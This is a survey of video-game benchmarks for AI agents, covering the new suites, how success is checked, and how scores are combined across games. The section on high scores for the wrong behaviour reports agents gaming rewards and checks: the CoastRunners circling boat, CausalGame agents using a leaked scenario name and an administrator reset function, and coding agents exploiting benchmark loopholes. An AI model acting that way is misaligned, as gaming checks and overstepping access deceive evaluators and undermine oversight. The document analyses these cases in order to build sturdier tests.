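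### New games and rebuilt missions

OmniGameArena, from June 2026, has twelve games that Lin and colleagues made for it. Seven are single-player, three are competitive and two are cooperative. The single-player games include an obstacle course, a shooting game, a search for hidden triggers and a puzzle in which the agent does jobs for other characters to escape. A model could not have read a walkthrough of any of the twelve games before release.

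Twelve agents played the seven solo games, and none led in all of them. GPT-5.5 had the highest score in four. Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly best at finding triggers, with 0.840 against 0.600 for the runner-up, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won the shooting game with 0.710. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led on the 3-D obstacle course but got only a fifth of the way to the finish on average. With five episodes per game, some of these leads are unreliable. In the escape puzzle, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 0.720 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.680, but GPT-5.5's scores had a spread of 0.370.

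In MidlineClash, two players race to fill orders in the same space. Kimi K2.5 beat Claude Opus 4.6 in all five matches in which Kimi was the first player, although Claude was much better at playing alone. Cooperation was harder still. GPT-5.5 had the highest score in both cooperative games, 0.368 in SharedFloor and 0.184 in HandoffRun. In HandoffRun, the partners have different roles and can enter different areas, so neither can fill an order without passing things to the other.

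Even these two games test only part of cooperation, because the partner is always another copy of the same model and presumably approaches the task in much the same way. An agent could do well at HandoffRun by assuming that its partner will act exactly as it would, but a human or an unfamiliar model might act quite differently.

GTAGym, from November 2026, concentrates on control. Chen and colleagues rebuilt 103 of its 150 tasks in 3-D, and the other 47 are shooting and sniping tasks that use still images from Grand Theft Auto V. They tested six models, and the best configuration, GPT-6 Astra with the Codex harness, completed 70.9% of the tasks, compared with 89.8% for people. Aiming at a still image is a very different skill from driving through a city. Without the still-image tasks, the same configuration's score works out at about 68%, and the human score at about 89%.

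Flying was the weakest category. The agent has to board an aircraft, take off, pass through points in the air in the right order, and land. GPT-6 Astra managed this in 8.3% of attempts, and even people managed it in only 45.8%. The agent has to control height, speed and angle together, and one GPT model reached the runway but corrected a steep descent too late and crashed. In the interception tasks, an agent would hit the target's car and then keep accelerating instead of braking to block the road, which let the target drive on.

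These examples fit a wider pattern in which agents often knew where to go but had trouble getting the vehicle there. Chen and colleagues looked for the first important mistake in each of 900 recordings and could classify it in 565. In 63.2% of those, the agent had misjudged the direction, strength or length of an action, or had failed to adjust as things moved around it. In the rest, it had made a mistake in seeing the scene or planning what to do.

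### Questions about play instead of play

Live tests are slow, and many of these suites run only a few episodes per game. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues released GameHorizon-Bench in September 2026. They recorded 5,000 hours of play by 100 experienced players in 21 games, including Valorant, Minecraft and Elden Ring, and turned the recordings into 5,000 multiple-choice questions. In some questions, the agent sees a few frames and an instruction and picks the sequence of actions that carries it out. In others, it gets a goal that takes a minute or two to reach and picks the series of smaller steps that leads there. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about a quarter right.

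Wang and colleagues could test 47 models this way, far more than in any of the live suites. Three were specialised game agents that can't answer questions, so the researchers compared each agent's actions with the four options and counted the closest match as its answer. Overall, the models were better at choosing the current action than at planning future actions or breaking a goal into steps. Giving a model the player's medium- and long-term goals improved its planning of future actions by 7.2 percentage points compared with pictures alone.

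Answering questions about a game well may not mean a model can play it well. The SIMA researchers had already found that still-image tests did not reliably predict success on longer tasks, so Wang and colleagues had 12 of their models attempt 20 longer tasks in Minecraft, made up of 62 smaller ones. In one, the agent has to collect milk, bake a cake and put it on a table. If the agent fails a step, the researchers reset the game to the point it should have reached, so they can still test it on the remaining steps. Models that answered questions better also tended to play better.

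This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers sorted the 47 models into four tiers by their answers and picked three from each, so the 12 included very good and very bad ones. Almost any sensible test would put such a group in roughly the right order, so the result doesn't show that the questions can separate two strong models with similar scores. The live tasks were also all in Minecraft, so they show little about whether the questions on Valorant predict skill at Valorant. Finally, the questions can't measure how precisely a model acts. In some of the Minecraft tasks it failed, Gemini 3.6 Flash understood what it had to do but put objects in slightly the wrong place.

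### What the suites cover and what they miss

The table compares the main benchmarks. The lengths are not strictly comparable, since some researchers limit time and others limit the number of steps.

| Benchmark | Year | View | Interface | Length of task | Abilities tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViZDoom, simplest scenario | 2016 | First-person | Screen image; three actions | Under 9 seconds | Aiming |
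| DeepMind Lab | 2016 | First-person | Screen image; looking, moving, firing | Depends on the level | Exploration, memory, aiming |
| MineDojo | 2022 | First-person | Images and text; Minecraft actions | Depends on the task | Following instructions, gathering, crafting, combat |
| SIMA | 2024 | First-person or over the shoulder | Screen image; keyboard and mouse | Mostly about 10 seconds | Following instructions, navigation, gathering, handling objects |
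| SIMA 2 | 2025 | First-person or over the shoulder | Screen image; keyboard and mouse | From a few seconds; some in sequences | The same, with more building, menus and combat |
| VideoGameBench | 2025 | Mostly 2-D | Screen image; game controls | A whole game | Planning, control, persistence |
| GameVerse | 2026 | Grid, 2-D and 3-D | Screen image; keyboard and mouse, or named actions | 40 seconds to 2 hours for a person | Reasoning, planning, control, learning from video |
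| PokeGym | 2026 | 3-D, behind the character | Four images per step; named commands | Up to 360 steps | Navigation, interaction, search, learning from failure |
| OmniGameArena | 2026 | 2-D and 3-D | Screen image; keyboard and mouse, or gamepad | One round of a game | Movement, reaction, planning, competition, cooperation |
| GameHorizon-Bench | 2026 | Recordings of 21 games; live Minecraft | Multiple choice; Minecraft actions | Clips of up to 8 minutes; 2 to 6 live steps | Recognising actions, planning, crafting |
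| GTAGym | 2026 | 3-D city; still images for shooting | Screen image; keyboard and mouse | Up to 300 turns, or 20 for shooting | Driving, flying, pursuit, escape, aiming |

Nearly every suite in the table tests whether an agent can find its way and interact with objects. Many also involve gathering or crafting, partly because so many use Minecraft or similar games. Suites now routinely require agents to follow written instructions. It makes sense to test these basic skills first, since an agent that can't reach an object is unlikely to manage more complex tasks.

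Cooperation is much rarer, and only OmniGameArena gives partners a shared task, in two of its games. Its three competitive games are also unusual because the opponents are other models, which can respond in unexpected ways. The pursuers and fleeing drivers in GTAGym, by contrast, follow scripts.

Almost none of these benchmarks include sound. SIMA 2, PokeGym, OmniGameArena and GTAGym all give the agent pictures without audio. A person playing a shooter often hears an enemy before seeing it, so an agent without sound has to turn and look more often. The scores also leave out conversation. SIMA 2 can ask a user to clarify an unclear request, but its success rates measure only the tasks it carries out.

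The largest gap in these benchmarks is learning over many hours. A person who takes up Elden Ring may play badly at first but competently within a week, having learned the controls, the map and the habits of dozens of enemies. GameVerse's longest game takes a person about two hours, and a model gets one set of notes between attempts. PokeGym and OmniGameArena allow ten rounds, but always on the same short task. In OmniGameArena, everything a player carries from one round to the next must fit into 1,200 tokens, perhaps two pages of text, which is enough for tips like "stay on a safe tile" but far too little for what a person learns about a large game in a week.

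## How is success judged, and can the check be fooled?

All of these benchmarks need a way to decide whether an agent completed its task. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the rules determine the result. Success is harder to judge when the task is an ordinary English instruction in a commercial game, such as "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot", an example from Abi Raad and colleagues.

A game stores the information its rules use. Valheim tracks the player's health, belongings and position because they affect what happens next. It presumably also stores where each loose stone lies, since it has to draw the stones. But nothing in the game depends on whether six stones form a pile, so its developers had no reason to write a function that tests for one. The words "to mark this spot" are also hard to check because they describe a purpose, and a player who empties a full bag may leave the same heap without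 meaning to mark anything.

A tester needs a definition of success, for example at least five stones within a metre of each other, close to where the player stood when the instruction arrived. Checking whether the result meets that definition requires the stones' positions, which outsiders can rarely get from commercial games.

Whatever the method, a check can pass a failed episode or fail a successful one. Suppose it passes a share α of the failures and fails a share β of the successes. An agent with a true success rate of p then gets a measured rate of

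m = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α.

If a check wrongly passes 5% of failures and wrongly fails 5% of successes, an agent that succeeds in 10% of episodes scores 14%, and almost a third of its passes are false. An agent that succeeds in 90% scores 86%, so the errors make the two agents look more alike than they are. False passes matter most for weak agents, which have more failures to misjudge.

### Reading the game's internal state

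The most reliable checks use ground-truth state. In SIMA's green-cube task, for example, the program reads the cube's exact position. These checks take almost no resources to run, but defining success is still difficult.

Chen and colleagues had to write many such definitions when they rebuilt Grand Theft Auto V missions for GTAGym. In one task, the agent has to get onto a roof. It passes if it is standing within 1 metre of the goal and within 15 centimetres of the roof's height. Without the height condition, an agent walking along the street underneath could pass the task. In driving tasks, the program checks the whole line the car travelled between two physics updates, because a fast car could otherwise cross the destination between them and get no credit.

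To complete an interception, the agent has to hit the target's car from the front and then block it. The target must stay at or below 3 metres per second for 1.5 seconds, while the agent stays ahead of it, less than 2.5 metres away and moving at no more than 4 metres per second. The slowdown also has to follow from a collision, so the agent gets no credit when the target brakes for a sharp corner.

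Such exact rules prevent many accidental passes, but they also make some failures harsh. GTAGym gives no partial credit, so an agent that holds the car for 1.4 seconds gets nothing. The rules do allow some shortcuts. In driving tasks, the agent may ignore the route on the map and cut across open ground if the car can physically get through. That is reasonable in a test of reaching places, but it makes a pass weak evidence that the agent can follow a road.

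In *GameWorld*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of check to 34 browser games, including Pac-Man, Tetris and the first-person shooter Wolfenstein 3D. They added code to each game to pass parts of its internal state to the evaluation software. They designed 233 state fields by hand, about seven per game, covering quantities such as score, position, lives and coins.

After every step, the software checks whether the agent has reached the target and measures its progress as (c − a)/(b − a), where a is the starting value, c is the current value and b is the target. An agent that has collected six of ten coins has made 0.6 progress. If the agent loses all its lives, the game restarts and the agent keeps playing until it runs out of steps, and the software keeps its best progress so far. This prevents one early mistake from ruining a good run, but the result may be the best of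 several attempts, which is higher than what the agent typically achieves in one.

Ouyang and colleagues call this evaluation noise-free, and the same state does always give the same result. But the evaluation can measure only what the fields record. An exact coin count can't show whether the agent obeyed an instruction to avoid enemies unless someone has also added a field for that. The method also needs games whose code the researchers can change, which rules out most big commercial releases.

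### Reading the screen

When testers can't access a game's internal state, they can look for signs of success on the screen. Abi Raad and colleagues used text-reading software, mainly in Valheim and No Man's Sky, which display a lot of text. The software can check tasks such as "mine carbon" or "open the exosuit menu", sometimes together with a particular key press. *SIMA 2* extended automatic checks to eight commercial games, partly by adding rules about pixel colours. A person has to write each check, but can then run it thousands of times with little extra effort.

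These checks can only detect events that show something recognisable on the screen, and it may appear for the wrong reason. For example, a message that the player has picked up wood may appear because the agent walked over a log on its way somewhere else. An agent that presses keys at random will also sometimes open the right menu for half a second.

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) measures progress through complete games from the 1990s by comparing whole pictures. The researchers saved a picture of each checkpoint from YouTube walkthroughs that list the time of each level in the description. Their software turns these pictures and every frame of the agent's play into perceptual hashes, short strings of bits that change little when the picture changes little. It then counts the bits that differ between a frame's hash and a checkpoint's, a number called the Hamming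 distance. For example, 10110100 and 10010110 differ in two places, so their distance is 2. If the distance is below a chosen threshold, the software counts the checkpoint as reached.

The agent's score is the timestamp of its furthest checkpoint in the walkthrough video, as a share of the video's length. If a level ends five minutes into a 100-minute video, finishing it scores 5%. The score therefore reflects how long an expert takes, not difficulty, so an easy ten-minute walk adds more to it than a hard two-minute fight.

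Checkpoints can also be far apart, so a score of 0% only means that a model didn't reach the first one. The best models of early 2025 averaged 0.48% over ten games because they reached one checkpoint, worth 4.8%, in one game and none in the other nine. Zhang and colleagues therefore also scored the play by hand on a finer scale, and confirmed that no agent got past the very beginning of any game.

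Picture matching works best when a checkpoint looks the same for every player, as the end of a level often does in an old 2D game. In a modern 3D game, two players can reach the same place with different camera angles, times of day and weather. A strict matching threshold would then miss real progress, while a loose one might accept a similar-looking street elsewhere as the checkpoint.

### Asking people

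People can judge almost any result that is visible in a recording, such as a pile of rocks. Typically, five people judged each SIMA video, all of whom had played the game for at least 16 hours. When the researchers compared agents with human players, they did not tell the judges that some of the videos showed people. This was sensible because a judge who expects an agent to fail may see failure in an ambiguous clip.

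Several ratings help if the judges make independent mistakes. Suppose each judge is wrong 10% of the time and the majority decides. At least three of the five must then be wrong for the result to be wrong, which happens with probability

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

Judges often make the same mistake for the same reason, so five people may do little better than one when the instruction is vague or a wall hides the crucial moment. Abi Raad and colleagues note that a perfect score may be impossible in their tests because judges disagree about the more ambiguous tasks.

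Human judging also takes a lot of time. Collecting five ratings for each of 1,000 ten-second videos takes about 14 hours of viewing, without pauses or replays. Five ratings of a single 23.7-hour run through Cyberpunk 2077 would take almost 120 hours. Researchers still rely on people when they have no better option. Chen and colleagues automated the checks in their rebuilt missions, but when they tested a model on 100 tasks in the actual Grand Theft Auto V, people had to check the results from video.

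### Using a model as the judge

A vision-language model can watch recordings more cheaply than people can, and GameVerse uses one to score seven of its 15 games. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a video of an expert playing the game, and the model listed the milestones with a time, title and description for each. It then compared the agent's play with the list. The score was the share of milestones the agent reached.

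The researchers checked both steps against human judgement. Two of the 12 milestones for Civilization VI contained inaccuracies, but none of those for Ace Attorney or Genshin Impact did. Most errors concerned small details, and people corrected the lists before use. Ten experienced players also rated, from 0 to 1, how well the milestones represented important points in each game. Average ratings ranged from 0.78 for Plants vs. Zombies to 1.00 for Ace Attorney.

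The next table compares the scores that the model and human judges gave to the same recordings of agents.

| Game | Model's average score | Human judges' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Baba Is You | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Ace Attorney | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Civilization VI | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Scene Investigators | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Plants vs. Zombies | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Genshin Impact | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Red Dead Redemption 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

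The model matched the human average in three games, but the agents achieved almost nothing in them, so there was little to disagree about. In the other four, its scores were 8% to 14% lower than the human ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to the model seeing only the separate frames that the agent had received, since a milestone could pass between two frames. With continuous recordings of human players, the difference was at most 5.6%.

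In Genshin Impact, every agent got stuck after one milestone out of seven, a score of about 0.14. The model's average was 0.12, which suggests that it missed that milestone, the only thing the agents had achieved, in roughly one recording out of six. The researchers checked all the published results by hand, so these mistakes shouldn't have affected GameVerse's main scores. A group that used the model without such checks would probably underrate its agents slightly.

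The SIMA 2 team used a Gemini model as a judge so that the agent could practise in the game ASKA without human supervision. The model scores a recording of each attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The researchers used a small set of examples to adjust the judge's instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences between pairs of recordings.

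Preferences between pairs of attempts are good evidence that the judge ranks attempts correctly, but they don't show what score should count as success. Two people may agree that one attempt to gather berries was better than another even though both failed. The cutoff of 50 therefore needs to be checked separately against human verdicts of success or failure.

Using the same judge for training and testing creates a further problem. SIMA 2 at first scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks in a fixed set from ASKA. After several rounds of training on attempts that the judge had scored, it passed 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. Some of this gain could come from learning to do whatever the judge scores highly, even when that isn't better play. *SIMA 2* also reports a more independent test, though of an agent that had practised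 on tasks set by Gemini rather than on the fixed set. People gave that agent instructions, and within an hour it had built a shelter, which was much further than the original SIMA 2 got. This is good evidence that practice with the judge taught real skills, but it doesn't show that the improved agent plays ASKA better than people do.

The methods differ most in which tasks they can cover:

| Check | Cost | Coverage | Typical error |
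|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth state | One written condition per task, then very cheap | Research environments and rebuilt games | A condition that is too loose or too strict |
| State exposed by added code | Hand-made fields for each game, then very cheap | Games whose code testers can change | No field for something that matters |
| On-screen text and colours | One written check per task, then cheap | Events that the game displays | A message that appears by accident |
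| Matching frames to checkpoints | Collecting the pictures, then cheap | Milestones that always look alike | Progress between checkpoints goes unnoticed |
| Five human ratings | High for every episode | Almost anything visible on video | Disagreement about vague tasks |
| Vision-language model | A model has to process every recording | Almost anything visible on video, in principle | Events missed between frames |

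### Scoring predictions instead of play

All of these checks require the agent to play. An easier alternative is to test how well the agent predicts people's recorded actions. The score is the average of log p(aₜ), where p(aₜ) is the probability the agent gave to the person's action at step t, so a higher score means better predictions. The SIMA researchers found that this score correlates at most weakly with success in play, and earlier studies had found much the same.

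An agent can score better at predicting a person's actions and still be worse at the task. In an invented example, a person walks towards a mushroom for 99 steps and then clicks once to pick it up. Agent A gives a probability of 95% to each walking step but only 1% to the click. Agent B gives 85% to each walking step and 90% to the click. The average natural logarithm of these probabilities is −0.10 for A and −0.16 for B, so A has the better score. But A will almost never pick up the mushroom when it should, while B probably will after wandering a little.

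The recordings also keep the agent on the person's path. In live play, a wrong turn takes the agent to places the person never visited, and it has to find its own way back, which prediction scores don't test. The scores also penalise an agent for passing a tree on the left when the person passed it on the right, even though both routes lead to the mushroom.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

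A check that always reads the game correctly can still reward the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case. CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had included it in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that a player's score would reflect how well the player raced.

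In a boat-racing game, an agent trained by reinforcement learning found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It drove in a circle, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. On average it scored 20% higher than human players without finishing the race.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a form of reward shaping. This means rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal, so that it doesn't have to discover the whole solution before it learns anything. Shaping can change which strategy earns the most, but one kind, called potential-based shaping, avoids this. The designer gives every state s a value Φ(s), such as the share of the course that the boat has completed. Leaving aside the discounting of later rewards, a move from s to s′ then earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a series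 of moves from s₀ to sₙ, the values in between cancel and the total is

Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If a score rewards only net progress, a boat that circles back to its starting point earns nothing, however many laps it does. In CoastRunners, the boat earned points for three more targets on every lap of the lagoon.

Chen and colleagues used a similar safeguard when they trained a model on GTAGym's walking tasks. The model earns 1 for reaching the destination. If it fails, it earns up to 0.3, depending on how much closer it is at the end than at the start. Any attempt that takes more than 100 turns loses 0.1, whether or not it succeeds. A failed attempt that starts 200 metres away and ends 50 metres away earns 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225, or 0.125 if it was slow. Walking in circles earns nothing extra because only the final distance counts. Even a slow success earns 0.9, which is more than any failed attempt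 can earn.

OpenAI suggested other ways to avoid the problem in training. An agent could imitate people, since most people would try to finish the race. A small amount of human feedback might also have stopped the boat from circling. Or an agent could learn from many similar games that the goal of a race is to finish, though it might learn the wrong goal from them. For a benchmark, the simplest fix is surely to record whether the boat crossed the finish line and how long it took.

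Even when a test has no loophole, an agent can pass it without using the instruction. Abi Raad and colleagues found that a version of SIMA given no instructions succeeded in 11% of a set of No Man's Sky tasks, compared with 34% for the full agent. Human judges scored these tasks, so misread on-screen text can't explain the result. Some instructions were as simple as "walk forward", which an agent trained on recordings of people will often do without being told.

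The 11% helps in interpreting the 34%. Suppose the full agent properly follows a share f of the instructions and passes the rest by luck at the same 11% rate. Then

0.34 = f + (1 − f) × 0.11,

which makes f about 26%. This is only a rough correction, because the full agent may be more or less lucky than the one without instructions. But it suggests that about a quarter of the full agent's successes owed nothing to the instruction. Few benchmarks report such a comparison, although it needs no new tasks.

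Agents that can write and run code have more ways around a check. In *CausalGame* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning in games, some agents' final reports were suspiciously well informed about the scenario. The researchers found that their own software had revealed the scenario's hidden name to the agents. Across the 13 affected models, the share of trials in which the report repeated the name ranged from 20% for Grok-4.20 to 62% for GLM-5.1, and stronger models generally repeated it more often. Some agents also tried to reset the game through an administrator's function after a failed submission.

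An agent that repeats a scenario's name has seen it, but may not have scored higher as a result. Still, the name may give away something the agent was supposed to discover by experiment. The researchers have since hidden the name and blocked agents from using the administrator's functions. They also found that agents' own reports of success were unreliable, which is a good reason never to use them as the check.

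Such flaws are common outside games. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, had coding agents search for loopholes in ten benchmarks of software, web and computer tasks. The agents found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on most of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. An agent that receives only a picture and can press only game keys has far fewer such opportunities, but it can still exploit the game's own rules, as the CoastRunners agent did.

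### Making accidental success harder

An agent can sometimes guess the task from the scene, as with the carrot beside the cutting board. Testers can limit this problem by giving different instructions from the same starting state. Suppose they write k instructions with goals that exclude each other, such as going first to different doors. An agent that ignores the instruction behaves the same way whichever one it gets, and each episode can satisfy at most one goal, so its average success rate can't exceed 1/k. With four doors, the limit is 25%, however well the agent guesses what people usually do in that room.

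This limit doesn't apply when the goals are compatible. An agent told to lift the green cube could lift every cube in the room and eventually get the right one, so SIMA's research environments contain distractor objects and fail an agent as soon as it touches one.

The human judges followed a similar rule and failed an agent that did something irrelevant before carrying out the instruction. This was sometimes harsh. Experienced players also failed, for example by opening the starship menu before recharging the mining beam, though someone who asked a friend to recharge the beam would hardly care about a quick look at another menu. The rule makes it less likely that an agent will pass by chance, but it also means that some real successes are marked as failures.

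SIMA 2's tests deal with accidental messages in a similar way. In the earlier tests, an agent passed as soon as the software detected the right text. Now the text must stay on the screen for several seconds, where that makes sense. An agent flicking through menus at random will rarely stop on the right one for that long, but one that recognises it can wait.

After finishing the task, the agent must stop within a limited number of further actions. An agent that collects wood and then keeps chopping may not have detected that the task was complete.

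Sequences of tasks make luck even less useful. If an agent passes each task by accident 11% of the time, and the accidents are independent, it will pass three in a row only 0.1% of the time. But a capable agent's errors compound too, as in Minecraft's diamond task, so an agent can score low on sequences even if it succeeds fairly often at the individual tasks.

SIMA 1's lower success rate on the revised tests can't be attributed to the stricter checks alone, because the researchers also changed the set of tasks.

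The new rules may suit SIMA 2 better than SIMA 1. SIMA 2's training data included examples of the agent doing nothing after finishing a task, so it had practised what the limit on later actions requires. It was also trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic success checks, whereas SIMA 1 never received its test results as a reward. Such training could teach an agent to satisfy the software without doing what the instruction means. But SIMA 2's lead over SIMA 1 was about the same when people judged the videos. If SIMA 2 had mainly learned to trigger the right text, its lead would probably have been much smaller with human judges.

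## How can results from games with different goals and physics be combined?

Even when a tester judges every episode correctly, different games can need different measures. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on twelve games and used a different measure for almost every one. It measured how far Mario ran before he died in Super Mario, the profit after 13 in-game days in the farming game Stardew Valley, the number of tower floors the player climbed in Slay the Spire, and the share of matches won in the war game StarCraft II.

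### Why raw scores can't be added

If a tester adds metres to coins, the total depends on the choice of units. Suppose one agent runs 20 metres further than another but earns 500 fewer coins. Its total is lower, but it would be higher if the tester measured distance in centimetres.

When raw scores are added or averaged, games with large scores dominate the result. For Bellemare and colleagues' best learning agent, a 10% improvement on the Atari game Asterix adds 99 points, which is more than the total score for a very good episode of ViZDoom's simplest scenario.

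Success rates all run from 0 to 100%, but the tasks differ in difficulty. Going to a building is easy in a game with ordinary movement. It is harder in Wobbly Life, where the character moves like a floppy rag doll, and in No Man's Sky it may involve flying a spaceship. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time in one game may therefore be more skilful than one that succeeds 80% of the time in another.

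### The human-normalised score

The usual remedy is to rescale each game's scores between two reference points:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random).

On a normalised scale, random play scores 0 and the human baseline scores 1. On one set of No Man's Sky tasks, Abi Raad and colleagues measured success rates of 34% for SIMA, 11% for a version of SIMA without instructions, and 60% for experienced players. If the version without instructions stands in for random play, SIMA's normalised score is (34 − 11) / (60 − 11), or about 0.47.

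The formula solves the problem of units, because multiplying all three raw scores by 100, or adding the same constant to each, does not change the result.

Some benchmarks leave out the random baseline, which can make weak agents look better than they are. Park and colleagues divide each score by the game's maximum. In their version of Super Mario, Mario runs to the right automatically and the model only decides how high he jumps. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model that scored 0 in most of the other games, covered 18.7% of the course, and the best model covered 38.0%. People finished the course. If random jumping does about as well as the small model, the best model scores only about 0.24 on a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 1.

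The human-normalised score depends on which people set the baseline, and it becomes unstable when people barely beat random play. If random play scores 90 and people score 100, an agent that scores 150 gets a normalised score of 6. If people scored 10,000 instead, the same 50-point lead over them would give a normalised score barely above 1. The score also has no upper limit, so one game can dominate an average even after rescaling.

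### One set of results, two winners

Two imaginary agents with these normalised scores show how much the choice of average matters:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Agent B | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Four reasonable ways of summarising the table give the following results:

| Summary | Agent A | Agent B | Winner |
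|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.24 | 0.76 | A |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.6 | B |
| Mean, with each score capped at 1 | 0.44 | 0.74 | B |
| Games won | 1 | 4 | B |

A's mean score is about three times B's and more than twice the human mean. But 10 of A's 11.2 points come from Game 1, and it scores close to random play in three of the other games. A is the better choice for someone who only cares about Game 1, but B copes better with a range of games.

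Real benchmarks have produced scores as lopsided as A's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) re-examined published results on 55 Atari games. Two agents, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, had normalised scores above 50 on James Bond. A score of 50 on one game out of 55 adds 0.91 to the mean, so an agent could play the other 54 at random and still appear almost at human level.

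### Keeping one game from deciding the result

Extreme scores don't distort the median, but it leaves out a lot of useful information. B's scores on its two worst games could drop to zero and its median would still be 0.6. An agent can therefore have a good median across many games while failing completely at almost half of them.

Capping each score at 1 keeps failures in the average and prevents one very high score from offsetting them. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a version of this called the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from a score of 1. It is 0.56 for A and 0.26 for B. Capping suits a benchmark that aims for human-level play. Once agents pass the human baseline on most games, as they have on Atari, a capped average no longer shows how they differ on those games.

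Counting wins ignores the margin, so B gets as much credit for leading by 0.1 in Game 2 as for leading by 0.5 in Game 4. Counting wins may also fail to produce an overall winner. Suppose three agents finish in the order X, Y, Z on one game, Y, Z, X on another and Z, X, Y on a third. X beats Y on two games, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two.

Average ranks put all the agents on one scale, but they ignore how far apart the scores are. In *Orak*, GPT-5 and GPT-4o tied with an average rank of 3.6, although their average scores work out to 57.8 and 53.9. GPT-5 scored 100 on the puzzle game Baba Is You, against 20 for GPT-4o, while GPT-4o did far better at StarCraft II. A rank also depends on which other models are tested, because adding a model that falls between two others pushes the lower one down a place.

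Agarwal and colleagues mainly recommend the interquartile mean. To calculate it, a tester sorts the scores from all games and runs, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With 26 games and ten runs of each, 130 of the 260 scores count. The closest equivalent for the five scores above is to drop one from each end, which gives A 0.40 and B 0.73.

The interquartile mean uses far more of the data than the median does, so it varies less between sets of runs. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' tests, reliably detecting a 10% improvement took 100 runs per game with medians and far fewer with the interquartile mean.

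The interquartile mean drops the worst quarter of an agent's results, which is a serious omission in a test of general ability because those results show most clearly what the agent can't do. An agent that fails completely at a fifth of the games can get the same interquartile mean as one that is merely poor at them.

### Rewarding breadth and partial progress

An average can instead give extra weight to the first signs of a new skill. Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. It has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to collecting a diamond. If sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i, its score is

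S = exp[(1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1.

This is a geometric mean, with 1 added to each percentage so that a single zero doesn't reduce the whole score to zero. Hafner argues that collecting a diamond 1% of the time instead of never is a meaningful advance, while collecting wood 95% of the time instead of 90% is not. In the formula, the diamond improvement adds ln(2/1) = 0.69 to the sum, about 13 times as much as the wood improvement, which adds ln(96/91) = 0.05.

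That preference depends on writing the rates as percentages. If a tester wrote them as fractions between 0 and 1 and kept the same formula, the diamond would add ln(1.01/1) = 0.010 and the wood ln(1.95/1.90) = 0.026, so the wood would count more. How much a rare success counts therefore depends on how large the added 1 is relative to the rates.

In Hafner's results, the ranking of two agents, PPO and Rainbow, depends on the measure used. PPO had the higher Crafter score, 4.6% to 4.3%, but Rainbow collected more reward per episode, 5.0 to 4.2. The rewards varied enough between runs that Rainbow's lead may be luck. Still, Hafner warns that such reversals can happen, because the agents train to maximise reward and can earn a lot of it by mastering the easy achievements.

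Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) also used a geometric mean in *AI GAMESTORE*, which tested seven models on 100 short games rebuilt from popular titles. They set the median human score in each game to 100 and clipped model scores to between 1 and 10,000. The best model, from 2025, averaged 8.5.

The lower limit strongly affects the average, because the models scored below 1 on 30–40% of the games. If 35 of the 100 scores were really zero, lowering the limit from 1 to 0.1 would multiply the average by 10^(−0.35), or 0.45, and the best model's score would fall from 8.5 to 3.8 without any change in how it played. The average is useful for comparing models under the same rules, but a score of 8.5 doesn't mean that a model has 8.5% of a person's ability.

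Milestone percentages are easier to interpret. Ouyang and colleagues report both the success rate and the average progress towards each task's target, and these two measures can rank agents differently. An agent that gets 60% of the way in each of ten tasks has an average progress of 60% and a success rate of zero. An agent that finishes five of the tasks and gets nowhere in the others has an average progress of 50% and a success rate of 50%.

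Partial progress may also require little skill. In GameWorld's endless-runner games, where the player dodges obstacles at speed, all 18 combinations of model and interface averaged between 49.0% and 55.6% progress. UI-TARS, with only 7 billion parameters, got 52.4%, and GPT-5.2 got 52.6%. Most likely, the early part of these tasks is easy for almost any agent. Comparing these scores with random play would show how much of the progress reflects skill.

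### Comparing an agent with other agents

Measuring human performance on hundreds of tasks is expensive, so some researchers compare agents with other agents instead. Abi Raad and colleagues trained a separate specialist agent for each environment, using only that environment's data. They divided SIMA's success rate in each environment by the specialist's and averaged the ratios, weighting every environment equally, which gave SIMA an average advantage of 67%.

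The ratio of a general agent's score to a specialist's is suited to testing whether training on many games helps an agent in each one, but it is a poor measure of how good the agent is. If specialists succeed at 10% of tasks in one game and 60% in another, and a general agent succeeds at 30% and 66%, the ratios are 3.0 and 1.1, and the average improvement is 105%. The average success rate rises only from 35% to 48%. Most of the 105% comes from the first game, where the specialist rarely succeeded.

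Researchers using Procgen, a suite of 16 games with randomly generated levels, had been dividing scores by those of PPO, an older learning method. Agarwal and colleagues found that the resulting averages depended heavily on a few games, and they recommend scaling scores by each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead.

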